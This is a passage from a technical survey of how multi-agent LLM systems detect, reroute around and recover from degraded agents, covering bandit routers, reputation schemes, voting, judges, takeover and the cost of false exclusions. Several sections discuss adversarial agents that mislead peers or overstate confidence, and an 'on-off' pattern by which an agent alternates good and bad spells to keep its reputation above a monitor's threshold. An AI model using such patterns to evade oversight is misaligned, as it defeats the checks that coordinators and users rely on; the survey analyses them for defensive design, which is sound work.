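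In an appendix, Taberner-Miller repeated the test with degraded scores from 0.05 to 0.85. Severity is the gap between the degraded score and the whole system's normal score of about 0.89, as a percentage of the normal score, so a fall to 0.75 is roughly 16%. Recovery counts as full if the system's average score after the repair is at least 97% of its score before the fault.

The router recovered fully from faults of up to about 17% when it had 608 requests after the repair, and from faults of up to about 30% when it had 1,216. After the most severe faults, the system reached about 90% of its earlier score with 608 requests and 93% with 1,216. All the curves were still rising or had already reached the earlier level, so Taberner-Miller attributes the shortfall to lack of time rather than a permanent limit.

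This definition of recovery is generous, because a repaired model raises the system's score even if it gets no work back. If Mistral's share had stayed at 50% after the repair, the average score would have been about 0.858, or 96.9% of the earlier level, just short of "full recovery". A system that never used Mistral again, and spent its budget on Llama and a little Gemini, would have scored about 90% of the earlier level. The result for severe faults after 608 requests matches this, which suggests that Mistral had got almost none of its work back by then.

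The evaluation replayed stored answers. Every score arrived without delay, only one model got worse at a time, and the appendix covered only one budget. Live feedback would be sparser and slower, so a router in real use would probably take longer to shift queries.

### Symphony-Coord's shortlist

Guan and colleagues use the same bandit method, LinUCB, in Symphony-Coord, but they add a shortlist of normally three agents so that LinUCB doesn't have to compare every agent for every subtask. The system ranks agents for the shortlist by how well their described abilities match the subtask, how often they have succeeded and how reliable they have been recently. LinUCB then chooses an agent from the shortlist.

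This version of LinUCB has no forgetting factor, and it learns a single formula for all agents instead of one for each. The formula combines six inputs: a constant, the match with the subtask, current load, latency, reputation and availability. If an agent starts giving wrong answers at its usual speed, only its reputation, a summary of past performance, changes. In the training run, uncertainty about the match's weight fell by 61%, but uncertainty about reputation's weight fell by just 1.5%, so the selector had apparently learned little about how reputation affects results.

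The reward also makes a decline harder to detect. A run gains points for a valid reply, gets a bonus for agreeing with the final vote and loses points for slowness. If the right answer is known, the system also adds or subtracts points for correctness, but it checks only the voted answer and gives every run the same result. If two healthy agents outvote a failing one, the failing agent therefore gets credit for their correct answer and misses only the agreement bonus.

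Such rewards arrive after the vote, so Guan and colleagues tested what happens when the selector updates every 5, 10, 20 or 50 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, updating after every ten gave nearly the same final accuracy as updating after each one, and longer delays lowered accuracy gradually. All agents were healthy throughout, so the test measures how late feedback slows ordinary learning, but not how many bad answers a system would accept during a fault.

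The shortlist can also leave out the agent that should take over. Guan and colleagues measured how often the shortlist included the best agent for a subtask, and how much reward the system lost on average because of omissions.

| Agents in pool | Places on shortlist | Test accuracy | Best agent kept | Average loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 83% | 85% | 0.054 |
| 20 | 3 | 86% | 81% | 0.063 |
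| 25 | 5 | 82% | 92% | 0.026 |
| 40 | 9 | 79% | 97% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 30 | 76% | 99% | 0.003 |

Accuracy was highest with a three-agent shortlist from a pool of 20, even though the shortlist omitted the best agent 19% of the time. Guan and colleagues conclude that longer lists add noise to the choice. They may be right, but the pool grew along with the list, so the results don't separate the two effects. If each accuracy figure comes from about 100 questions, as in the component ablations, its standard error is also around four points. For a coordinator, the omissions matter most during a fault. If the usual agent degrades and its best substitute is not on the list, the second stage can't choose that substitute, however much it learns.

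### What its failure test measured

Guan and colleagues claim in their abstract that agent failures are followed by better recovery. They tested this in a simulation, taking the rates of errors, badly formatted output and slow replies from a small number of real calls to five agents. Partway through the simulation, they degraded an agent that had been performing well.

| Policy | Successful calls before | Successful calls after | Tasks to recover |
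|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.0% | 40.7% | Did not recover |
| Fixed rule | 50.3% | 51.7% | Did not recover |
| LinUCB, learning stopped | 89.7% | 17.0% | Did not recover |
| LinUCB, still learning | 89.3% | 83.7% | 69 |

The comparison between the last two rows is strong evidence for continued learning. However, the test counted a call as successful if it finished without an error, in the required format and, optionally, on time, without checking whether the answer was right. The test therefore covers crashes and service faults, which ordinary failover could also detect, but not gray failure.

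A second experiment kept the agents the same but switched the questions from medicine to school mathematics and back. Accuracy rose from 69% on the first 100 mathematics questions to 77% on the last 100. Without further learning, it fell from 69% to 65%. This supports the claim about changing tasks, but the experiment did not test a failing agent.

The theory does not fill the gap. For sudden changes, the proof assumes the selector can restart at exactly the right moment. For gradual changes, Guan and colleagues describe a sliding window, but the printed formula reverses the effects of window length. A longer window should reduce noise and increase the error from outdated data, but in the formula the noise term grows and the outdated-data term shrinks. The system they built has neither restarts nor a window.

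### When the failing agent is fast

Many routers also reward speed, which can lead them to choose worse agents. A common method multiplies quality and latency by fixed weights, then subtracts the latency term from the quality term. Chu and colleagues give an example with a weight of 0.4 on quality and 0.6 on latency. A provider with quality 0.1 and no delay scores 0.04, while one with quality 0.65 and the maximum delay scores −0.34, so the router picks the first provider even though it is almost always wrong.

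The paper's router, LQM-ContextRoute, divides quality by a factor that grows with latency instead of subtracting latency. Its main score is quality/(1 + latency/*L*), where *L* is a reference time of 1.5 seconds. At a latency of 1.5 seconds, the second provider scores 0.65/2 = 0.325, and the first still scores only 0.1. A provider with zero quality scores zero however fast it is. This matters for degraded agents because some faults make an agent faster. For example, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026 to cut delays, and a router that subtracted latency might have sent Claude Code more work.

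Chu and colleagues tested the idea on yes-or-no questions with three providers that were right 64%, 52% and 12% of the time. The least accurate provider was also the fastest. A sliding-window UCB router that subtracted latency from each provider's score averaged 41% to 46% accuracy, depending on the pattern of load, while LQM-ContextRoute reached 58% to 63%. Only the providers' latencies changed during the test, and their accuracies stayed fixed. The paper has no test in which a provider's answers get worse over time, so it shows that the router avoids a provider that has always been bad, but not that it moves queries away from one that becomes bad.

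In the closest example, an agent answered 100 questions using two search services, Brave and DuckDuckGo, and Brave failed halfway through and stayed down. In one version, the agent could switch services by itself after a failure. The table gives the average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Router | Agent can switch | Agent cannot switch |
|---|---|---|
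| Fixed preference for the stronger service | 0.400 | 0.134 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 0.295 | 0.261 |
| LQM-ContextRoute | 0.304 | 0.254 |

When the agent could switch services itself, the learning routers did worse than the fixed rule. The fixed rule used the better service while it worked and lost little when that service failed, whereas the learning routers also sent some queries to the weaker service. When the agent couldn't switch, learning nearly doubled the score. A gray failure is closer to this case, because a well-formed wrong answer doesn't prompt the agent to switch. It is also harder to handle, because the learning router has to rely on a judge to detect the error.

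LQM-ContextRoute estimates quality over a window, so it should eventually respond when a provider declines. It also reduces the exploration bonus of any provider that seems worse than the best one. A provider that seems 30 points worse loses 23% of its bonus. This avoids some bad answers during a fault but makes the router slower to detect that a provider has been repaired.

### Reputation without a central router

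In some systems without a central router, each agent chooses which other agents to message based on its own record of how they have performed. The usual record is a Beta reputation, named after the probability distribution that describes uncertainty about a rate. It stores two numbers per agent, *x* for bad results and *y* for good ones, each starting at 1. The estimated rate of bad results is *x*/(*x* + *y*), and the estimate becomes more certain as *x* + *y* grows.

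Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, use this method in a system called RAPS. After each message, the recipient's "watchdog", a language model that checks for errors, marks it as bad (*s* = 1) or acceptable (*s* = 0). The record then becomes

*x* ← λ*x* + *s* and *y* ← λ*y* + (1 − *s*),

where λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.98, the record represents about 50 messages. If an agent's error rate rises from 15% to 45%, its estimated rate reaches 30% after about 34 messages. This is the same exponential forgetting as before, with one difference in timing. The record fades only when a new message arrives, so an agent that everyone avoids keeps its bad reputation indefinitely. A repaired agent can recover its standing only if someone sends it work.

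An agent that relied only on its own experience would learn slowly that another agent was failing, since the two may rarely interact. RAPS therefore lets it ask other agents for their records, following a method that Buchegger and Le Boudec developed for wireless networks in 2004. The method works in three steps.

1. The agent updates its own record from what it has just received.
2. It compares each report with its current opinion. The difference between the two estimated rates, divided by their combined uncertainty, must stay below a limit δ. A report beyond the limit also counts against the witness.
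3. It adds a small fraction ω of the accepted reports' *x* and *y* to its own.

Suppose agent A's record of agent C is *x* = 3 and *y* = 17, or 15% bad, and a witness reports *x* = 18 and *y* = 22, or 45% bad. If A accepts the report with ω = 0.1, its record becomes *x* = 4.8 and *y* = 19.2, or 20% bad, which is still much closer to A's original record than to the witness's report.

The comparison in the second step protects A from lying witnesses, but it can also block early warnings. In this example, the two estimates differ by 2.7 times their combined uncertainty, so A would reject the report if δ were 2, even though the witness may have been the first to deal with C after its decline. A report with the same 45% rate based on only eight messages would pass because it is less certain, but it would hardly change A's estimate. The test therefore tends to reject honest reports of a change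 when they are based on more evidence.

RAPS makes an exception for witnesses that the agent already trusts, which should let their reports through. But the printed inequality is presumably backwards, because it accepts witnesses whose score is above a threshold, and that score rises when their reports disagree with the agent's opinion.

### What the RAPS experiment covered

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with some agents instructed to mislead the others. The table shows accuracy with and without the reputation system.

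| Sound agents | Misleading agents | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

The gain is large, and it holds even when most agents are misleading and a simple vote would fail. It probably comes mostly from the watchdogs, since they check each message directly and run on the same model as the agents. A weaker checker, or one that shared the agents' mistakes, would have given the reputation system worse evidence. The checks require an extra model call for every message they cover.

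No agent changed during a run, so the misleading agents were bad from the start. The experiment shows that reputation can separate sound agents from misleading ones, but it doesn't test the forgetting factor. An agent that earned a good reputation and then degraded would have been harder to identify.

### Edge weights in AgentNet

Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentNet*, reduce reputation to a single number for each pair of agents. Every agent can carry out a task, split it or forward it to another. The connection from agent *i* to agent *j* has a weight, and each forwarded task updates it:

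new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × success.

The system removes the connection if the weight is at or below a threshold. If α is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, an agent whose success rate falls from 85% to 55% would lose the connection after about 17 tasks, going by the average.

Four failures in a row would also be enough to remove a connection, because they lower a weight of 0.85 to 0.56. An agent that is right 85% of the time has such a run once in about 2,300 tasks on average, and other unlucky patterns make false removals even more frequent. Once a connection is removed, no tasks pass through it, so no success can raise its weight. Unless something else restores connections, the system gradually loses healthy ones. A longer memory would delay this loss but also slow the reaction to real faults.

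It is also unclear how much the weights influence where work goes. In Yang and colleagues' published algorithm, an agent forwards a task to the other agent whose recorded abilities best match it. Those abilities also fade and update with experience, but the agent doesn't use the edge weights to make that choice. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an implementation that does use them. The implementation starts with five fully connected agents and weights of 1.0, updates the weights from results and execution time, and removes weak connections from the list of neighbours. The paper's main evaluations load a trained network and keep it fixed, so they can't show how quickly the weights respond when an agent gets worse.

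### Good, bad and good again

All these records average over time, so an agent's earlier good answers can offset its later bad ones. Researchers who study trust in networks call this an on-off attack if it is deliberate. A fault that comes and goes, such as a server that fails only under heavy load, has the same effect.

Suppose a router uses an agent as long as its estimated accuracy is at least 75%, with a memory of 50 answers. A healthy agent has an estimate of 85%. If its actual accuracy drops to 55%, it can give about 20 answers before the estimate falls to 75%, including six more wrong ones than usual. If it recovers just before the router would stop using it, 80 normal answers bring the estimate back to 83%. The agent can repeat this cycle without losing work, even though about a fifth of its answers come from bad spells.

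A longer memory makes each spell longer. With a memory of 500 answers, the first spell could last about 200 answers and add 60 wrong answers. With an unlimited memory and 10,000 good answers on record, it could last 5,000 answers and add 1,500 wrong ones. Forgetting limits the credit an agent can accumulate, which is a reason to use it besides speed.

But with a short memory, the coordinator also loses evidence of earlier bad spells. It can keep that evidence longer by letting bad results fade more slowly than good ones. If λ is 0.995 for bad results and 0.98 for good ones, the alternating agent has an average estimated error rate of about 50%. These estimates are higher than the true error rates, and a healthy agent with 15% errors would show 41%, so the coordinator has to compare agents with a baseline calculated in the same way. The gap between the alternating agent and a healthy one is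 then about nine points, compared with five when λ is 0.98 for both kinds of result.

Running a cumulative-sum test alongside the router stops an agent from building up credit with good answers, because the test's sum can't fall below zero. But with a threshold of ln 1,000, the test takes 27 bad answers on average to raise an alarm. Many spells of 20 bad answers would therefore end without one, and the good answers in between would bring the sum back to zero. So the coordinator would also need a lasting record of past alarms and near-alarms.

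Each of these defences makes it harder for a genuinely repaired agent to regain queries. With λ at 0.995, the weight of its old errors takes 138 answers to halve, compared with 34 at 0.98.

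## What protects the answers given before the fault is confirmed?

Rerouting helps only with future queries. In the six-agent example, the cumulative-sum test takes about 27 answers to detect a fall from 85% to 55% accuracy, and about 12 of those answers are wrong. The coordinator can stop some of the wrong answers from reaching users by asking several agents and taking a vote, by checking each answer before using it, or by also sending a suspect agent's queries to a second agent. Each method requires extra calls. If an agent has already started a long task, the coordinator must also decide whether to let it finish.

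### Asking three agents and taking a vote

Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question and the coordinator uses the majority answer. Two are right 85% of the time and the third has fallen to 55%. If they err independently, the majority is right in three cases:

- All three are right: 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.55 = 39.7%.
- Only the degraded agent is wrong: 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.45 = 32.5%.
- Only one healthy agent is wrong: 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.55 = 14.0%.

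With one of three agents degraded to 55% accuracy, the majority is right about 86% of the time, compared with 94% when all three are healthy. The degraded agent affects the result only when the healthy ones disagree, which happens on 25.5% of questions. Giving its vote less weight would not help, because even a small weight breaks a tie. If a second agent also fell to 55%, the majority would be right only 72% of the time, less often than a single healthy agent.

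A vote triples the number of calls. The coordinator can get the same answers with fewer calls by asking two agents first and a third only if they disagree. With one degraded agent in the pool of six, this takes about 2.3 calls per query, but disputed questions take longer.

Voting helps less if the agents' errors are not independent. If three healthy agents always made the same mistakes, their vote would be right 85% of the time and the extra calls would be wasted. If they gave identical answers on 40% of questions and answered independently on the rest, the vote would be right about 90% of the time. In the worst case, two of the three share a failing backend, and the majority is right only 55% of the time.

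### Checking an answer, or asking again

Voting also requires answers that the coordinator can match, and two good programs or reports rarely look alike. For such work, a judge can check the output before anyone uses it. The Inspector in the earlier fault experiments checked messages between agents this way, and *MeshHeal* uses a committee as the judge.

The lenient judge described earlier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it rejects an answer, the coordinator asks another agent and uses the second answer unchecked. When the degraded agent answers first, the judge accepts a right answer 49.5% of the time and a wrong one 13.5% of the time. In the other 37% of cases, the question goes to a healthy agent, which is right 85% of the time, so the final answer is right 0.495 + 0.37 × 0.85 ≈ 81% of the time.

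The coordinator can also limit the extra calls to agents it already suspects. It sends a suspected agent's queries to a second agent too, uses the second agent's answers, and keeps scoring the first agent's answers. A false alarm then causes only some duplicate calls, so the coordinator can set a lower threshold for duplication than for exclusion. With a threshold of ln 100 instead of ln 1,000, duplication would start after about 18 answers, and the system would accept about five extra wrong answers instead of eight.

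The table compares these methods in the pool of six, with one agent at 55%. The second column covers queries where the degraded agent answers first or is one of the three voters. The last row applies once duplication has started.

| Method | Accuracy when the degraded agent takes part | Average accuracy of the pool | Calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55% | 80% | 1 |
| Vote among three | 86% | 90% | 3 |
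| Check, then a second agent after a rejection | 81% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Second agent for the suspect's queries | 85% | 85% | 1.2 |

The figures for checking are probably a little high. They rest on the assumption that the second agent does as well on rejected questions as on others, though many rejected questions will be hard. Checking is still attractive when the judge is a small model, since each judgement then takes less compute than the full call counted in the table.

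### Filtering answers without a central judge

Agents can also check each other. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Anchored Consensus, a protocol for agents that exchange answers directly.

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with, and scores the answers it receives from them.
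3. It looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards up to *F* of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It revises its answer in the light of those it has kept and their scores. The agents repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.

The protocol assumes that no reliable agent has more than *F* faulty neighbours. It also needs a network connected well enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Otherwise the filter could split the network into parts that no longer communicate. Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for *F* up to 3, so the protocol allows for three faulty agents out of seven, more than the classical limit of under a third. However, the guarantee is weaker. Lee and colleagues prove only that every answer an agent keeps scored at least as high as the lowest-scored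 answer from a reliable agent, which means little if the scores are poor.

The protocol outperformed CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on each agent's own report of its confidence, in tests where the adversarial agents always reported full confidence. On the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500, with four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, all connected to one another, the final majority answer was right 74.4% of the time with the protocol and 47.2% with CP-WBFT. On competition problems from HMMT-25, with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries, the figures were 93.3% and 10.0%.

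This is a good reason not to trust an agent's stated confidence, but it is weaker support for the protocol. On HMMT-25, the four sound agents got every problem right before the exchange, and the adversaries got every one wrong, so a plain vote on the first answers would have scored 100% with seven calls. The protocol scored lower, and it needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds, or 91 for seven agents and six rounds. On MATH-500, however, the exchange raised the stronger agents from 68% to 72% and the weaker ones from 42% to 55%.

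Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident faulty agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. They tested one kind of attack, on single questions, with seven or nine agents. The weak agents were weak from the start, so the experiments don't cover an agent whose quality falls during a run.

### Taking over a task in progress

Votes and checks need a finished answer, and an agent that has been struggling with a task for an hour may not have produced one. Robotics researchers faced this problem early because a broken robot often can't report that it is broken. *ALLIANCE* (Parker, 1998) describes a team of robots that reallocate tasks without a central coordinator.

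Each robot keeps a number, called its motivation, for every task it can do, and takes on a task when that number reaches a threshold. The number starts at zero and grows at a rate called impatience. It grows quickly if nobody is doing the task and slowly, for a limited time, if a teammate has announced that it is doing it. The motivation returns to zero if the task no longer needs doing, the robot is busy with another task, a teammate has just started this one, or the robot has given it up.

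A teammate's announcement resets the motivation only the first time. Parker explains in *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* that if every announcement reset it, a robot that kept trying and failing could block the task permanently.

Acquiescence, the counterpart of impatience, makes a robot give up a task. After a set time without success, the robot yields the task if another robot has started on it. After a separate time limit, it gives up even if no other robot has started. An extended version, L-ALLIANCE, learns these times from experience. A robot allows its teammate about as long as it would need itself, which it estimates as its average time over recent attempts plus one standard deviation. If its attempts average 50 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, it waits about a minute.

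Parker illustrates the idea with two robots that unload a truck. Robot A takes boxes off the truck and robot B moves them to a conveyor belt. A's camera gets dirty, so A can't find any more boxes. A doesn't know this and keeps announcing that it is unloading. B notices that no boxes are arriving, becomes impatient and takes over. This is a gray failure, and B detects it because it gives more weight to the missing boxes than to A's announcements.

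The experiment used three small wheeled robots, GREEN, BLUE and GOLD, in a mock clean-up of hazardous waste. They had to locate two spills, move both to a collection point and report progress from time to time. GREEN began the search, and the experimenters obstructed it. When GREEN had not finished after a while, BLUE started its own search, using a different method because its side sensors had failed in earlier runs. GREEN then stopped searching. In another run, the experimenters removed BLUE while it was moving a spill. GOLD, which had been making the progress reports, took over that job, so the two remaining robots had to keep interrupting their work to report progress.

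These runs show that takeover works on real robots, but they don't measure how much time or quality it saves compared with another method. The approach also depends on seeing whether the task is getting done. A missing box is easy to notice, but a fluent wrong report looks like finished work. Language-model agents would need a test or judge to provide the information that the robots got from their sensors.

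Parker also proves that, under certain conditions, the team either completes its mission or has suffered a robot failure. One condition is that no robot ever adds to the remaining work. A degraded coding agent can break this condition by writing faulty code into a shared project, and patience then does more harm than it did with the robots.

### Running a backup copy

The coordinator can leave a task with a slow agent, give a copy to another agent, and use whichever result comes first. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes how Google did this in a system that divides large computations among many machines. A job could finish only when its slowest machine did, and a machine with a bad disk might read data at 1 megabyte per second instead of 30.

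When a job was close to completion, the master started backup copies of all the tasks still running. A task counted as done as soon as the original or the backup finished. This normally increased computing use by no more than a few percent, because only the last tasks had copies. Without the backups, a large sorting job took 44% longer.

MapReduce could accept the first result because most of its tasks gave the same output on any working machine. Two agents may give different answers, and a degraded agent that skips part of the work may well finish first, so a coordinator should accept the first answer that passes a check. It should also keep the two copies from both acting on the outside world, because a payment sent twice is harder to reconcile than duplicate files. In MapReduce, each copy wrote to private temporary files, and the system made only one copy's output final.

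### When the agent would have corrected itself

Taking over too early wastes good work, because agents often notice and fix their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using computers and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as self-corrected if the agent fixed it without outside help before the recording ended.

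| | Computer-use tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Self-corrected | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
| Median steps to correction | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction | 78 steps | 48 steps |

In computer-use tasks, agents eventually correct about 55 of every 100 errors they make, at least half of those within two steps. A coordinator that replaced an agent at its first error would therefore interrupt a successful correction more than half the time. Waiting two steps makes the decision easier, because the agent will go on to correct at most about 38% of the errors that remain. If an agent makes a mistake at step 15 of a 20-step task, waiting adds two steps, whereas starting over with another agent discards 15. Waiting is a bad idea, though, if the next step can't be undone.

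The chance of correction depended on the model. On tasks where all three computer-use models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. A degraded agent may also correct fewer errors than it normally does, so the overall rate could be too high for the agent the coordinator most needs to judge.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, but 18.0% when they corrected only some and 20.6% when they corrected none. Part of that difference may come from task difficulty, because errors in easier tasks are easier to fix and success is more likely anyway.

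Duan and colleagues also built a predictor, ReCoF, that estimates whether an agent will recover when it makes an error. It identified 59% to 75% of the lasting errors, depending on the model. About 70% of its warnings were right, so if a coordinator acted on every warning, about three in ten interruptions would stop an agent that would have recovered. The study used existing recordings and didn't test interventions, so it can't show whether they would have improved the results.

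### Changing the plan halfway

If the coordinator steps in, it can often keep the finished part of the task. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) represents the available tools as a graph with weighted connections. A router uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the router sets the weights of that tool's connections to infinity and calculates a new route from the current step. It calls a language model only if no route is left.

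In one scenario, an agent looks up an order, refunds the customer through the payment service Stripe and then fails to send a confirmation because email is down. The router keeps the refund and sends the confirmation by text message.

Bholani compared three designs in 19 scenarios from customer support, travel booking and content moderation. The router handled all 19 correctly with nine model calls. ReAct, a design in which a language model reasons about every step, also handled all 19 correctly but needed 123 calls. A fixed workflow with a prepared fallback for each single failure made no model calls. It went wrong in three scenarios where several tools failed together, each time skipping a step without reporting an error.

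The tools and the language model were simulated, so the result supports the routing logic but is weak evidence of how the router would perform with real services. Bholani also notes that the scenarios left out tools that return incorrect data. The router's monitor reacts to timeouts, error messages and refused connections, which a gray failure doesn't produce. Keeping finished work can then do harm. If a degraded lookup tool had returned the wrong customer, the new route would have kept the mistake and confirmed a refund to the wrong person.

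### Rechecking work already delivered

By the time the coordinator confirms a fault, some bad answers have usually reached other agents or users. The coordinator then has to work out which answers to recheck and who has used them.

The search for wrong answers should start where the decline probably began, which is earlier than the alarm. In the cumulative-sum test, the most likely starting point is just after the sum was last at zero. The true start may be earlier, so a margin is sensible. In the six-agent example, the coordinator would recheck about 27 answers to find about 12 wrong ones. If the agent was one of three voters, the coordinator would need to recheck only the votes on which the other two disagreed, which are about a quarter of the votes.

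MapReduce offers a partial model for the next step. When a machine failed, the master reran the tasks whose output was stored on it and told the machines waiting for that output where to find the new copy. Machines that had already read the old output could carry on, because it was normally correct. Bad output from an agent is different, and everything built on it needs another look:

- **Later steps.** The coordinator replaces the bad output and reruns the steps that used it. If the replacement leads to the same result at some step, nothing after that step has to change, provided it had no other link to the bad output.
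- **Mixed versions.** Dean and Ghemawat warn that if a task can give different outputs, two later tasks may read different versions of it. A language model rarely writes the same text twice, so all later steps should use the same replacement.
- **Stored copies.** Shared memory, caches and summaries may contain the bad output long after the coordinator has corrected the original.
- **Actions outside the system.** Rerunning a step does not recall a payment or an email. Someone has to arrange a repayment or send a correction, which is why checks are most valuable just before such steps.
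- **Scores of other agents.** An agent that worked correctly from bad material may have received low scores for the result. The coordinator should remove those scores from its record, or it may exclude a healthy agent for the degraded one's mistakes.

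## What does it cost to exclude a healthy agent?

A coordinator can exclude a healthy agent because of an unlucky run of answers, a faulty judge or another agent's mistakes. The system loses the agent's working time, its vote and any skill that no other agent has. The remaining agents take over its queries, and the extra load can lead to further exclusions.

### Capacity, skills and votes

Suppose each of the six agents is busy 75% of the time, so together they do 4.5 agents' worth of work. If the coordinator excludes one, the other five are busy 4.5/5 = 90% of the time. If it excludes two, the remaining four would have to be busy 112.5% of the time, so a backlog builds up. If a query takes a minute on average, the backlog grows by 30 queries an hour.

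Delays grow well before that point. In the simplest queueing model, queries arrive at random, each agent has its own queue and handles one query at a time, and handling times follow an exponential distribution. The average time from arrival to completion is 1/(1 − ρ) service times, where ρ is the share of time the agent is busy and a service time is the average time to handle one query. When agents are busy 75% of the time, this is 4 service times, and at 90% it is 10. With one queue shared by all agents, the figures would be only about 1.3 and 2.5, but excluding two agents would still overload the rest.

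Unfinished conversations add to the load when they move. A model server keeps its processing of earlier text in a cache so that it doesn't have to repeat that work at every turn. An agent on another server that takes over the conversation has to start without that cache. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that one server took about 0.15 seconds to process the prompt for the next turn of a 21,600-token conversation with the cache, and 2 seconds without it.

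The loss of a rare skill can outweigh the loss of capacity. Suppose a tenth of all queries need a legal database that only one agent can use. That agent answers them correctly 85% of the time, and the other agents 30%. Excluding the specialist lowers the system's accuracy by 5.5 points, while keeping an ordinary agent that has fallen from 85% to 55% lowers it by 5 points. In *MeshHeal*, exclusion also removes a reviewer, because only agents in normal standing with the relevant abilities may review. Chen and colleagues still let an excluded agent relay messages, so excluding it doesn't cut connections in the network.

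Excluding a healthy agent also makes voting less accurate. If the coordinator excludes one of three healthy, independent voters and settles disagreements between the other two at random, accuracy falls from 94% to 85%, the same as for a single agent. A replacement that always gives the same answer as one of the remaining two doesn't help. Even if the excluded voter's accuracy really had fallen to 55%, keeping it would have been slightly better, with the vote's accuracy at 86%.

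### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of agents are degraded, and a test flags 90% of degraded agents and 5% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 agents, it flags 9 of the 10 degraded ones and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones. Only about 15% of the flagged agents are degraded, because healthy agents are so much more common. A coordinator that excluded every flagged agent would exclude more than five healthy agents for each degraded one.

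If false alarms are independent, the same test would flag at least two of six healthy agents in about one round out of 30. With hourly tests, excluding the flagged agents would overload a pool at 75% use about every 30 hours, even if no agent had a fault.

A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to 77%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Asking the same judge to score the same answers again wouldn't provide that independence. The share also depends on how common degraded agents are. If a recent backend change made it likely that 10% of agents had degraded, a single alarm would be right 67% of the time.

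### When exclusion is worth its cost

The coordinator can compare two expected losses over the coming period, each measured against a system in which the agent is healthy and working.

- *D* is the loss from keeping the agent if it is degraded. If the probability of degradation is *p*, the expected loss from keeping it is *pD*.
- *E* is the loss from working without the agent. It is the same whether the agent is healthy or degraded, because an excluded agent does no work either way.

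Excluding an agent is worthwhile if *pD* > *E*, or equivalently if *p* > *E*/*D*. If *E* is larger than *D*, the coordinator should keep the agent even when it is certain that the agent is faulty.

Suppose an answer is useful only if it is right and arrives within 20 service times. In the queue above, a share e^(−20(1 − ρ)) of answers arrives too late, which is 0.7% at 75% use and 13.5% at 90%. With six agents at 75% use, excluding a healthy one would lose about 66 useful answers over the next 600 queries. Keeping one whose accuracy had fallen to 55% would lose about 30. The table gives the probability of degradation above which exclusion is worthwhile.

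| Normal use of each agent | Fall to 75% accuracy | Fall to 55% | Fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| 65% | 58% | 19% | 8% |
| 70% | Never | 65% | 26% |
| 75% | Never | Never | 88% |

At 60% use, an alarm that is right only 15% of the time is enough to justify excluding an agent that may have fallen to 55%, but at 65% use it no longer is. A little spare capacity therefore matters more than a much better test.

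The time limit strongly affects these figures. A system that runs overnight with no deadline loses much less by excluding an agent, provided the others can still keep up. If a wrong answer is three times as bad as a late one, the thresholds fall to roughly a third.

### How exclusion can spread failure

Wrongly excluding one agent from the pool at 75% use raises the average time at the other five from 4 to 10 service times. Some tasks now reach their time limits, so agents return unfinished work or skip checks. Their scores fall and the coordinator excludes another agent, which overloads the remaining four. After a third exclusion, the load is 150% of capacity. All the agents now look degraded, although none had a fault at the start.

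A metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone because the system's own reaction sustains it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) sets out a framework for such failures. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) stud­ies 22 cases from 11 organisations, a few of them only probable. Retries sustained more than half of the cases, and engineers usually had to reduce the load to end a failure.

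Huang, Magnusson and colleagues prove that a system can't get stuck in this way if its normal load is below *C*/(*w*_L × *w*_C). Here *C* is normal capacity, *w*_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and *w*_C is the largest factor by which it can divide capacity. For the six agents, *C* is 6, the load is 4.5 and, without retries, *w*_L is 1. If feedback can exclude two agents, *w*_C is 6/4 = 1.5 and the safe limit is 4, so the pool is vulnerable. Capping exclusions at one agent lowers *w*_C to 6/5 = 1.2 and raises the limit to 5, so the pool is safe. Even with that cap, allowing one retry per query raises *w*_L to 2 and lowers the limit to 2.5, which makes the pool vulnerable again.

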